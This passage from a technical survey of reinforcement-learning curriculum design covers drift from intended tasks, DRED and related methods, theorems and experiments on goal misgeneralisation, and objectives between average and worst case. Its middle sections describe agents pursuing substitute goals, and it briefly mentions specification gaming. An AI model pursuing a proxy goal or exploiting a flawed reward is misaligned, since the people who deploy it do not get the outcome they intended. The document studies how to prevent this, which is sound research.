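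Both remedies require the true frequencies of hidden conditions, or a simulator that reproduces them. Designers may know these frequencies from records or the rules of a game, or they can estimate them from training samples. Jiang and colleagues warn that bias in an estimate, for example of the demographics of a system's users, carries over to the policy. Suppose the designer of the fruit task believes that the apple is correct 70% of the time, but the true figure is 85%. An agent trained with that estimate always eats the banana and averages 1.5, while the minimax regret policy would average 1.74 and always eating the apple would average 2.55.

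## Curricula that drift away from the intended tasks

Designers usually allow far more levels than the agent will meet in deployment. If the agent can see everything that matters, the extra levels may do no more than use up training time and network capacity. The harm can be much greater if the extra levels contradict a regularity that the agent should rely on.

Suppose moss grows on one side of a fork in a maze, and the agent earns 1 for choosing the side with the goal. In the intended mazes, the goal is on the mossy side nine times in ten, but the level space allows it on either side. An agent that follows the moss has a regret of 1 whenever the goal is on the other side, so a regret-maximising adversary selects those mazes until the moss no longer predicts where the goal is. The minimax regret policy chooses a side at random and averages 0.5 in the intended mazes, where following the moss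 would average 0.9.

Domain randomisation can also weaken the cue. If 95% of the training mazes place the goal at random and 5% are intended ones, following the moss leads to the goal only 52% of the time. Following it is still the better choice, but the agent has only a weak signal to learn from.

Which side the goal is on is a hidden condition. But a designer often can't write down how that side depends on the visible tiles, and may have only some examples of intended levels.

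### A maze where colours point to the goal

Garcin, Doran and colleagues built a larger task of this kind in *DRED* (data-regularised environment design). The agent sees four tiles ahead and two to each side. Green moss is more common on open tiles near the goal, and orange lava is more common among the walls far from it. Stepping on lava ends the episode without reward, and reaching the goal earns up to 1, depending on speed. A good agent therefore explores mossy areas first and avoids areas with a lot of lava.

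The researchers call levels that follow this pattern in-context and all others out-of-context. They generated 512 in-context levels for training and held out another 2,048 for testing. They also made 448 edge cases, with new wall patterns and much less moss, and 216 large mazes with nine times the area. Half of the edge cases also had much more lava. All the test levels keep the link between moss and the goal.

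Two methods trained only on the 512 known levels. One sampled them uniformly, and the other used prioritised level replay. Domain randomisation, robust level replay and ACCEL did not use the known levels. They started from a generator that places the start, the goal and up to 60 other tiles at random. ACCEL-D started with the known levels and edited them. VAE-DRED and EL-DRED combined known levels with new ones.

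The researchers measured drift in two ways. They first recorded how often each type of tile occurred at each distance from the goal, and compared this distribution in the training levels, p, with the one in the known levels, q. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JSD}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when p and q are identical. The second measure, the shift gap, is the agent's average return on the levels it is training on minus its average return on the known levels.

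The table gives average returns over five runs and the divergence at the end of training.

| Method | Known levels | Held-out levels | Edge cases | Large mazes | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-DRED | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| EL-DRED | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Prioritised replay of known levels | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Uniform sampling of known levels | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0 |
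| ACCEL-D | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| ACCEL | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Robust level replay | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

The best policy for the intended levels must average at least about 0.82, so robust level replay loses at least 0.58 in average return and ACCEL loses at least 0.53. Domain randomisation, which has no adversary, also loses at least 0.44, so most of the loss seems to come from the random generator. Robust level replay uses the same generator and scored 0.14 lower than domain randomisation, but this difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

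ACCEL had a shift gap of 0.66, so its agents had learned to do well on their own training levels but not on the intended ones. An agent that had learned nothing would have a gap of zero. Robust level replay had a gap of 0.18, but this varied too much between runs to be informative (standard deviation 0.45).

High divergence does not always lower return. Prioritised replay of the known levels had the same divergence as ACCEL-D, yet its agents did as well on held-out levels as agents trained on uniformly sampled levels. The replay changed how often the agent saw each level, but every level still had moss near the goal.

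### The opposite danger

Agents trained only on known levels can also do worse on new ones. Agents trained by uniform sampling solved 99% of the known levels but only 77% of the held-out ones. An agent can learn to recognise a level from its first observation and walk straight to where the goal was last time. In a new level that begins the same way, it goes to the wrong place.

The difference between average return on training levels and on held-out levels is called the generalisation gap. Garcin and colleagues use an existing theorem that bounds it by

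$$\text{GenGap}(\pi)\le\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(L;\pi)},$$

where |L| is the number of training levels, expected returns never exceed D/2 in size, and I(L;π) is the mutual information between the levels and the policy, which they describe as how much the agent's behaviour reveals about which level it is in. If this information stays the same, four times as many levels halve the bound.

An agent that does equally badly on both sets has a small gap but a low return. In the table, domain randomisation, ACCEL and robust level replay have almost no gap.

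The researchers studied the gap in Procgen, a set of 16 video games, with 200 training levels per game. They trained a simple classifier to guess the current level from the agent's internal representation. The classifier was right 49% of the time after uniform sampling, compared with 0.5% by chance. Its accuracy fell to 35% after value-loss sampling, which favours levels where the agent predicts its return badly. Small prediction errors can be a sign of memorisation, because a network that predicts the return on each level perfectly must be able to tell the levels apart. Value-loss sampling avoids levels with small errors.

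Value-loss sampling raised test scores by an average of 30% over uniform sampling. But suppressing memorisation can also prevent useful learning. When sampling directly favoured levels that were hard for the classifier to identify, the classifier's accuracy fell to 19%, but training scores also fell sharply and test scores were no better than with uniform sampling.

In three of the 16 games, value-loss sampling did not improve test scores and lowered scores on the training levels. From the per-game results, these appear to be FruitBot, Miner and StarPilot. The researchers added training levels to Miner, but this did not fix the drift. Test scores rose under uniform sampling, while under value-loss sampling the gap between training and test scores shrank only because training scores fell. The agents trained with value-loss sampling still did well on the levels it favoured, and the shift gap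 accounted for the difference from uniform sampling.

### Generating levels from examples

DRED tries to avoid both memorisation and drift by making new levels that resemble the known ones. The main version, VAE-DRED, uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress levels into short codes and rebuild them:

1. Before the agent starts learning, the autoencoder trains on the 512 known levels.
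2. The system picks pairs of known levels, interpolates between their codes and decodes the results into new levels.
3. The agent plays each new level without updating its policy. The system stores the level if the agent solved it at least once and its value loss is higher than that of the lowest-scoring generated level in the buffer.
4. The agent trains on a mixture of known and generated levels.

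The sampling rule for the last step is

$$P=(1-\rho)\left[(1-\eta)\,P_{\text{known}}+\eta\,P_{\text{all}}\right]+\rho\,P_{\text{stale}}.$$

The first distribution favours known levels with high value loss, and the second favours levels with high value loss across the whole buffer. The third favours known levels that the agent has not played recently. In the experiment, ρ was 0.3 and η rose steadily from 0 to 1, so known levels made up at least 65% of all draws during training.

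The autoencoder does not need a description of what moss means. More than 70% of the levels it made by interpolation were solvable, and they tended to keep the link between moss and the goal.

The researchers claim 1.2 times the return of the next best baseline on held-out levels and two to three times on harder ones. The table supports these figures if EL-DRED counts as a version of their method rather than a baseline. The returns are 0.82 against 0.68 on held-out levels, 0.74 against 0.37 on edge cases and 0.37 against 0.12 on large mazes. The comparison with ACCEL and robust level replay is less even because those methods had no examples of the intended task.

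EL-DRED replaces the autoencoder with ACCEL's random edits. It differs from ACCEL-D only in that η rises during training instead of being set to 1 from the start. This schedule alone raises performance on held-out levels from 0.49 to 0.77, and the autoencoder adds another 0.05. Practising mainly on known levels early in training therefore mattered more than how new levels were made.

### Curricula with a known target distribution

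Even if the designer can sample from the target distribution, training on those samples alone can fail when the tasks are too hard for an untrained agent to earn any reward. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this approach on a task that required reaching a position very precisely. Agents trained only on target tasks did worse than those trained with any other strategy in the comparison, including uniform sampling of all tasks.

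Their method, ProCuRL-Target, looks for easier tasks that help with the target ones. A gradient step on task c changes the return on a target task c\* by approximately the step size times the inner product of the two tasks' gradients. In a simple model with one decision and two actions, this product depends on how much the agent can still learn on each task and on how similar the tasks are. The method therefore samples pairs of tasks with probability

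$$P(c^*,c)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,Z(c)\,Z(c^*)\,e^{-\lVert c-c^*\rVert}\right),\qquad Z(c)=\frac{V(c)}{V_{\max}}\left(V_{\max}-V(c)\right),$$

and trains the agent on c. Here V(c) is the agent's estimated return, $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return and β sets how selective the choice is. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, Z(c) is the learnability p(1 − p), ignoring discounting.

When the agent never solves any target task or has mastered them all, every Z(c\*) is zero and the method samples all tasks equally. In the experiments, task selection shifted towards the target tasks, then back towards uniform sampling after the agent succeeded.

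Tzannetos and colleagues compared the method with seven other strategies, including prioritised level replay. It did best on the precise reaching task. It also did best, by a large margin, in grid worlds where the target was to clear a blocked door, unlock it and pick up an object. Three quarters of the available tasks in those grid worlds were neither of the target type nor of the two types most similar to it. When the target was a single hard task of steering through a gate, two of the other strategies eventually matched the method.

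Training on levels outside the intended set can therefore help if they teach the agent something useful for the levels inside it. The method depends on how it measures similarity, and these experiments used the distance between task parameters. That measure could treat two mazes as similar even if moss points towards the goal in one and away from it in the other.

### Other ways to anchor the curriculum

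*Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity* (Costales and Nikolaidis, 2024) introduces DIVA, a method that requires only measurements of the intended levels, not the levels themselves. Someone training a household robot, for example, may know the typical dimensions of houses without having any simulated houses. DIVA repeatedly mutates levels and keeps a collection that covers the target range of each measured feature.

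Researchers tested DIVA with generators whose random levels were nearly all alike, such as one that usually placed the goal near the middle row of a grid. Robust level replay and ACCEL did much worse than DIVA, although they had about three times as many interactions with the environment. They had too few relevant levels to choose from, so a better way of scoring levels would not have helped much. The researchers deliberately made the generators difficult, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

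*Grounded Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) keeps a regret-maximising adversary but restricts it to the codes of an autoencoder trained on target tasks. With a fixed probability, the robot trains on a target task instead. In a navigation benchmark, robots trained this way reached the goal in 81.9% of trials, compared with 76.2% when they trained only on target tasks and 76.4% when target tasks were removed from the mixture. As with DRED, training directly on known tasks helped even though the generator had already learned from them. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the "real" target tasks came from a simulator's own generator.

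A learned generator does not by itself keep training close to the intended tasks. According to *TRACED* (2025), the ADD method steers a diffusion model towards high-regret levels, but starts from tasks sampled uniformly from the whole level space. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) is closer to DRED in this respect. It applies prioritised level replay inside a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to the agent. Each stored "level" is a starting state and a number of steps to imagine from it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* notes that world models learn from example trajectories which observations are feasible. The recorded data therefore limit what the adversary can choose.

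### What worst-case protection remains

Anchoring replaces the original level space with the set of levels that the generator can produce. Let $V_G$ be the minimax regret value over this smaller set. It cannot exceed V, because a policy with a regret of at most V on every level also has it on every level in the subset. If a share δ of the intended distribution lies outside the set and returns range from 0 to R, a minimax regret policy for the generated levels satisfies

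$$\text{cost in average return}\le(1-\delta)\,V_G+\delta R.$$

For example, if $V_G$ is 0.1, R is 1 and the generator misses 5% of the intended levels, the cost is at most 0.145.

Removing irrelevant levels may not be enough. At the mossy fork, one intended maze in ten has its goal on the side without moss, so a generator trained on intended mazes can produce both kinds. An adversary that can choose freely between them would still make the agent pick a side at random. To prevent this, the designer must also limit how far the adversary can change the frequency of each kind, for instance with a penalty for departing from a reference distribution. VAE-DRED limits the change by reserving 30% of its draws for a rule that does not use the score. It also uses value loss instead of exact regret, so it does not guarantee a minimax regret policy.

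In robust level replay, a rare but dangerous level may also never reach the adversary if random sampling doesn't produce it, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues note. Editing can produce rarer levels, but ACCEL-D's results show that unrestricted edits easily lead away from the intended task.

VAE-DRED made agents more robust within the intended task, at least on average. Its agents earned twice the return of those trained with domain randomisation on the edge cases, although such levels had almost no chance of occurring in the training set. But moss lay near the goal in all of these edge cases. An agent that has learned to follow moss would probably do badly in mazes where moss leads away from the goal, so a designer who thinks such mazes might occur has to include them in the training set.

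Adversarial selection can also help when the specifications that anchor the curriculum are slightly wrong. Costales and Nikolaidis added robust level replay's selection rule to DIVA and tested the combination with two collections of racing tracks. Performance did not improve significantly with the collection that matched the target well, but with the collection built from slightly wrong specifications, it rose to about the level DIVA had reached with correct specifications.

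## Rare situations that average-case training neglects

An agent at the mossy fork does well to follow the moss because it cannot see the goal. If it could, walking straight to the goal would be best in every maze, wherever the moss grew. An adversary that separated the moss from the goal would then not lower the agent's return. It might also be needed, because an agent that trains on mazes where the two nearly always coincide can learn to walk to the moss even when it can see the goal.

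Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent in unfamiliar levels but pursues a substitute goal, which leads to the same behaviour as the true goal in most training levels but different behaviour elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. DeepMind (2022) stresses that this can happen even if the reward is correct, unlike specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a poorly chosen reward.

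### How an average hides the failure

A rare failure has little effect on average return, as the mouse task of Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrates. The mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner, and the substitute goal is to reach that corner. The discount factor is 0.999 per step, so ten wasted steps lower the return by about 1%. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes. The table shows the returns of three hypothetical mice as a share of the best possible return.

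| Mouse | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reaches the cheese ten steps late | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Always goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

The slow mouse and the corner-seeking mouse have the same average return, so a method that stops within 0.01 of the best average could produce either. Their worst cases are very different. Conditional value at risk would also distinguish them, because over the worst 1% of mazes the slow mouse averages 0.99 and the corner-seeking mouse averages 0.

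The agent also has few rare mazes to learn from. The experiments trained it on batches of 256 mazes. If the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of mazes, a batch contains two or three such mazes on average, and all the others reward going to the corner. If the cheese is outside the corner in one maze in 100,000, the agent would encounter only about 16 such mazes in a run of 200 million steps.

### What the theorems guarantee

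Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a finite set of levels, each either ordinary ("non-distinguishing") or distinguishing, and a policy that observes the whole level. On an ordinary level, every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the true one. On a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the substitute goal falls more than C short of the best true return. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training distribution and a larger share β of the intended distribution P.

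Their first theorem concerns policies whose average return in training is within ε of the best. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, then at least one of these policies is optimal for the substitute goal in use and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}[U_\theta(\pi)] \;<\; \max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}[U_\theta(\pi')]-\beta C.$$

The proof uses a policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere and falls more than C short on every distinguishing level. It loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. When deployed, it loses more than C on a share β of levels. The corner-seeking mouse is such a policy when α and ε are both 0.01. If someone then uses it only in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, it earns nothing.

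The second theorem concerns policies whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable. V is zero here because the policy observes the whole level, so its regret is at most ε on every level, and its average return is within ε of the best achievable for any intended distribution over the level space. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within δ of the highest, the bound grows to ε + δ. Conversely, a policy whose average return is within ε of the best achievable on every distribution must meet the minimax regret condition, because a distribution can consist of a single level.

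The same ε is a much stricter requirement on the worst case than on the average, so the comparison between the two objectives is uneven. An average shortfall of ε in training allows an average shortfall of at most ε/α on the distinguishing levels. If α is 1%, training to within 0.001 of the best average would limit the loss on those levels to 0.1, which rules out the corner-seeking mouse. Training for average return can therefore prevent goal misgeneralisation, but the rarer the distinguishing levels are, the closer it has to get to the optimum. The theorems do not show that a regret-based method reaches a small ε as easily as an ordinary one does; that depends on the training algorithm.

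The guarantee also weakens if the agent cannot observe the whole level. The bound then becomes ε plus the difference between V and the lowest average regret that any policy can achieve under the intended distribution. At the mossy fork, V is 0.5 and a policy that follows the moss has an average regret of 0.1, so the bound allows a loss of 0.4 even when ε is zero, and the minimax regret policy loses exactly that much. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues could address this weakness. It would help where policies tie on worst-case regret, as with the T-mazes, but not at the fork, where following the moss lowers average regret but raises worst-case regret.

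### Three tasks with a tempting substitute

The experiments used three tasks on a 13 × 13 grid, in all of which the agent sees the whole maze:

- **Cheese in the corner.** Mazes with the cheese in the top-left corner are ordinary, and most of the others are distinguishing.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese usually lies on a dish, and the substitute goal is to reach the dish. Reaching either one ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish gets nothing. The agent's input marks the dish six times and the cheese once, which makes the dish easier to learn.
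- **Keys and chests.** The mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys in themselves wastes time on keys it cannot use.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried mixes with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomisation, robust prioritised level replay and ACCEL. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so they could produce new distinguishing levels only from ones ACCEL had already found.

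Both regret-based methods ran with two estimates of regret. One is the highest return the agent has achieved on a level minus its latest average return. The other replaces the highest past return with the true maximum, which a program finds by solving the level. Designers rarely have such a program for a realistic task, so the exact version indicates how well the methods might do with better estimates.

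### How rare was too rare

Agents trained with domain randomisation failed on distinguishing levels unless these made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. The agents that failed still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried surplus keys, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn the task. In an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022), which Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite, moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to prevent this kind of failure.

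In the corner task, every regret-based method still succeeded when the cheese was elsewhere in 1% of mazes, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact best returns succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to one in 100,000. At that lowest share, ACCEL would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing mazes from the generator in the cheese tasks, but it could then fill its buffer with edited copies of them. Robust level replay can train on such a maze repeatedly but cannot make edited copies of it, and it was generally less robust, especially with estimated regret.

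The records of training levels support this explanation. With one exception in the keys task, the adversaries selected distinguishing levels more often than the random generator produced them. As these levels became rarer, the adversaries selected them less often and the agents succeeded on them less often.

None of this visibly reduced return on ordinary levels, where all three methods earned a high return in both cheese tasks with every training mix. The same was true in the keys task, except for agents that trained only on distinguishing levels and had never seen a maze with few keys and many chests. The high returns fit the theory, because the two objectives do not conflict when the agent sees the whole maze. Using the return-minimising score, by contrast, had ruined performance on both kinds of level.

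Regret-based training took longer because the agent also has to play levels it does not learn from. A run in the cheese tasks took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomisation. However, giving domain randomisation twice the time would not have closed the gap in the dish task. When the cheese was off the dish in one maze in a thousand, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps, but when such mazes were rarer, further training helped little. Even after 1.5 billion steps, it was less robust than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

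The adversary also helped when the rare levels covered only part of what the agent would meet in use. In one experiment, the cheese in the distinguishing mazes was always within a small area around the corner, while in the test it could be anywhere. The regret-based methods still prevented misgeneralisation in some cases, while domain randomisation did badly whatever the size of the area. But when the researchers took one agent per training setting and moved the cheese around a single maze, some agents trained on regret still failed at particular positions, so they did not have the uniformly low regret that the theorem requires.

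### Why the agent learns the substitute

The first theorem shows only that at least one near-optimal policy has the wrong goal. Whether training produces such a policy depends on what the network learns most easily. In the dish task, all the methods were fairly robust when the input marked the dish only once, like the cheese, even with few distinguishing mazes. Marking the dish more times made domain randomisation much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

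In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, either in one stage or in two stages with a different goal object in the second. They offered each trained agent pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. The agents' choices depended more on shape than on colour, and what they had learned to value in the first stage still affected their choices after the second. When the two goal objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have.

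This suggests another reason a few rare levels may not correct an agent. A mouse that already goes to the corner gets its reward in every ordinary maze, so it may learn little about the cheese from those mazes. Brown and Young did not vary how rare a goal was within a stage, so their experiments do not test this directly.

### What the adversary has to find and measure

If the generator never produces a level that distinguishes the intended goal from the substitute, and edits cannot create such a level, choosing among the levels cannot help because all of them are consistent with the substitute goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example of this ambiguity. An agent trained on labels that are always correct might learn to predict the correct labels or the labels a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training if the two kinds of label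 always agree there.

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere or swap the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even though the generator produced no distinguishing levels. The designer still had to decide that those features could change. A designer who allows such edits without knowing which regularities hold where the agent will be used risks the kind of loss that ACCEL-D suffered in the *DRED* mazes. If designers cannot produce distinguishing levels at all, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as letting the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

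Estimated regret can also mislead the adversary, as it did in the keys task. A mouse that hoards keys rarely opens all three chests quickly by chance, so its highest past return on such a level can be well below the true maximum. If it has never opened more than one of the three, for example, its estimated regret may be near zero while its true regret is about 2. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation and was misled more than robust level replay was. Its ability to copy levels helps when regret is exact, but here it seems to have amplified the error.

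The method also needs a correct reward on the rare levels, and designers are most likely to make mistakes on levels they seldom think about. If the program wrongly rewards some behaviour in one maze in ten thousand, domain randomisation will rarely expose the agent to the error. A regret-maximising adversary may select that maze repeatedly, because an agent that behaves as the designer intended has high regret there under the faulty reward.

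### When the rare levels matter

The main test measured return on distinguishing levels alone, so it shows the largest benefit that regret-based training could bring. Suppose this training raises return by G on distinguishing levels and lowers it by c on ordinary ones. It then raises average return only if

$$\beta G>(1-\beta)c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \beta>\frac{c}{G+c}.$$

In the experiments, c was close to zero, so the method would have been worth using at almost any β if training time did not matter. If c were 0.02 and G were 0.9, β, the share of distinguishing levels in use, would have to exceed 2.2%. If these levels are as rare in use as in training, the average improves only slightly, even when c is zero. For example, if they make up 1% of levels, replacing the corner-seeking mouse with a perfect one raises the average by only 0.01.

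A designer may still care about a rare failure because of the harm it does, but regret does not measure harm directly. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that theoretical results based on shortfall from the optimum cannot distinguish merely suboptimal outcomes from harmful ones. They propose comparing the value an agent achieves with the value that would result if nobody deployed it, and they count the agent as harmful only if it falls below this baseline. They measure how bad the harm is on a scale from the baseline down to a second reference value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want.

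Suppose a robot could create 100 units of value on one level but creates only 50, while on another level it can create no value and causes damage worth 20. Its regret is 50 on the first level and 20 on the second, so a regret-maximising adversary selects the first, where the robot is already useful. Average return also fails to distinguish a missed gain from an equal amount of damage. By the standard of Marklund and colleagues, the corner-seeking mouse does no harm, because the cheese would also go uneaten without the mouse.

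## Objectives between the average and the worst case

Average return weights a failure by how often it happens, while minimax regret gives it full weight however rare it is. Most objectives between these extremes limit how far the adversary can move the level frequencies from a reference distribution. The natural reference is the intended distribution P, if the designer knows it at least roughly.

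### Three limits on the adversary

The simplest compromise is a weighted sum of the average regret and the largest regret,

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}[\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)]+\lambda\max_\theta\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta).$$

Average and worst-case performance can be combined in a weighted sum of the agent's average regret over a distribution of levels P, with weight 1 − λ, and its worst-case regret, with weight λ. Minimising this sum gives the best average return under P when λ is 0 and minimax regret when λ is 1. This is equivalent to letting a regret-maximising adversary choose the level in a fraction λ of episodes and drawing the level from P in the rest.

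Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average regret over the worst fraction α of levels. In its dual form, the adversary picks a whole distribution Q but can't make any level more than 1/α times as common as it is under P:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\max_Q\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(\theta)\le\frac{P(\theta)}{\alpha}.$$

When α is 1, Q must equal P, and the objective is the average. As α approaches 0, the cap disappears and the adversary can put all the probability on the worst level.

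The third approach sets no hard limit but charges the adversary for leaving P. The charge is a price T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy:

$$\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)]-T\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}=T\ln\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\left[e^{\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)/T}\right].$$

The adversary's best choice is $Q(\theta)\propto P(\theta)\,e^{\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)/T}$, so a level's weight grows exponentially with its regret. Q stays close to P when T is very large and concentrates on the levels with the highest regret as T approaches 0.

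Osogami's *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* proves similar equivalences for planning problems in which the adversary changes the transition probabilities at every step. Minimising the expected exponential of total cost, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma C}]$, is the same as minimising worst-case expected cost with a relative-entropy penalty on the adversary. (The paper gives the penalty's coefficient as γ, but the equality requires 1/γ.) Letting the adversary multiply each transition probability by at most 1/α at every step corresponds to applying CVaR repeatedly. This is much more pessimistic than applying the cap once, because the factors multiply. With α at 0.5, ten steps can make a sequence of events 1,024 times as likely. In environment design the adversary usually picks the level once, so the cap applies once.

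CVaR and the relative-entropy penalty exclude levels that never occur under P, but such irrelevant levels can still affect the weighted sum if its maximum is taken over the whole level space.

The weighted sum and CVaR can also differ in how they rank policies that tie on worst-case regret. If the average has any weight, the weighted sum ranks the policy with the better average higher. In the T-maze example, it would therefore favour an agent that also solves the ordinary mazes, without the separate rounds that Beukman and colleagues use. CVaR may leave the two policies tied. If T-mazes make up 10% of the intended levels and α is at most 10%, CVaR depends only on the T-mazes once the agent does better everywhere else, and learning can still stall on them.

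### The icy road again

In the icy-road example, 5% of roads are icy. Driving fast has a regret of 14 on ice, and driving slowly has a regret of 4 on a dry road. If the car drives fast with probability q, its average return is 5.9 + 3.1q. Its largest regret is 14q when q is at least 2/9. The table shows the best policy under each objective.

| Objective | Setting | Chance of driving fast | Average return | Largest regret |
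|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | λ below 0.18 | 100% | 9.0 | 14 |
| Weighted sum | λ above 0.18 | 22% | 6.59 | 3.11 |
| CVaR | α above 0.225 | 100% | 9.0 | 14 |
| CVaR | α below 0.225 | 22% | 6.59 | 3.11 |
| Relative-entropy charge | T = 1 | 32% | 6.88 | 4.43 |
| Relative-entropy charge | T = 2 | 41% | 7.17 | 5.74 |
| Relative-entropy charge | T = 4 | 60% | 7.75 | 8.37 |
| Relative-entropy charge | T = 6 | 79% | 8.34 | 11.01 |
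| Relative-entropy charge | T above 8.3 | 100% | 9.0 | 14 |

The best policy under the weighted sum and under CVaR changes abruptly because driving fast is the best response until ice makes up two roads in nine. Under the weighted sum, the adversary can raise the share of icy roads to 0.05 + 0.95λ, which reaches 2/9 when λ is about 0.18. Under CVaR, it can raise the share to 0.05/α, which reaches 2/9 when α is 0.225. With a smaller λ or a larger α, ice stays too rare to make slowing down worthwhile. Once the adversary can exceed 2/9, it can exploit a car that always drives fast by choosing more ice, and one that always drives slowly by choosing more dry roads. Only the minimax regret mixture can't be exploited by changing the share of ice.

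With the relative-entropy charge, the adversary has to pay for every shift towards ice. Raising the share from 5% to 2/9 is worth the price only if regret on ice exceeds regret on dry roads by about 1.69T. The car's choice of q determines this gap, so at the best policy

$$14q-4(1-q)=1.69\,T.$$

A higher T allows a larger gap, so the car drives fast more often. Its policy changes a great deal, but the adversary still ends up with two icy roads in nine for every T below 8.3.

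The jump also occurs because the trade-off is a straight line. Between the mixture and always driving fast, each extra point of average return raises the largest regret by about 4.5 points. A weighted sum therefore selects one end of the line or the other, except at the single weight where all the points tie.

Adding an intermediate action can put a corner in the line. Suppose the car can also drive at a medium speed, which returns 9 on dry roads and 0 on ice. Its average return is 8.55 and its largest regret is 4, far lower than for any mixture of fast and slow with the same average. The weighted sum now selects the medium speed for any λ between about 0.04 and 0.40. The weighted sum is therefore most useful when the agent has good compromises that don't require choosing between actions at random.

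If the weighted sum and CVaR used return instead of regret, they would still switch policies at the same values of λ and α. The new policy would be to always drive slowly, because ice has the lowest return whatever the car does, and the average return would fall to 5.9 instead of 6.59.

### Computing the whole trade-off

Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, study a weighted sum of a policy's nominal return, which is its return under the designer's best guess of the parameters, and its worst-case return. They call a policy efficient if no other policy has a higher nominal return with the same worst case. They show that every efficient policy maximises the weighted sum for some weight, and that any policy that maximises it with a positive weight on both parts is efficient.

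If only the rewards are uncertain, an algorithm can find solutions for all the weights in one pass. It first solves the problem for one extreme weight, then moves from one corner of the set of possible solutions to the next as the weight changes. The number of steps is finite but can be exponential in theory. The designer can then see the whole trade-off before choosing a policy.

Xu and Mannor tested this on the problem of when to replace a machine whose running costs are uncertain and rise as it wears out. The policy at one end of the trade-off has a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28, while the policy at the other end has costs of 18.76 and 25.68. Full protection thus raises the nominal cost and lowers the worst-case cost by about 12% each. When they drew 300 sets of costs at random for each policy, the policies that focused on nominal cost did well on average but worse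 under measures that heavily penalised high costs.

Uncertain transition probabilities make the problem harder because the best policy may have to remember how it reached a state. In one counterexample, the agent can reach the same choice by two routes. The safe action earns 5, and the risky one earns 8 in the nominal case and 4 in the worst case. On the first route, the agent faces the choice only in the worst case, so it should take the safe action. On the second, it faces the choice in both cases, so if they are weighted equally it should take the risky action, which scores 8 + 4 = 12 against 5 + 5 = 10 for the safe one. A memoryless policy can't choose correctly on both routes because it can't tell them apart.

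### Training on the worst episodes

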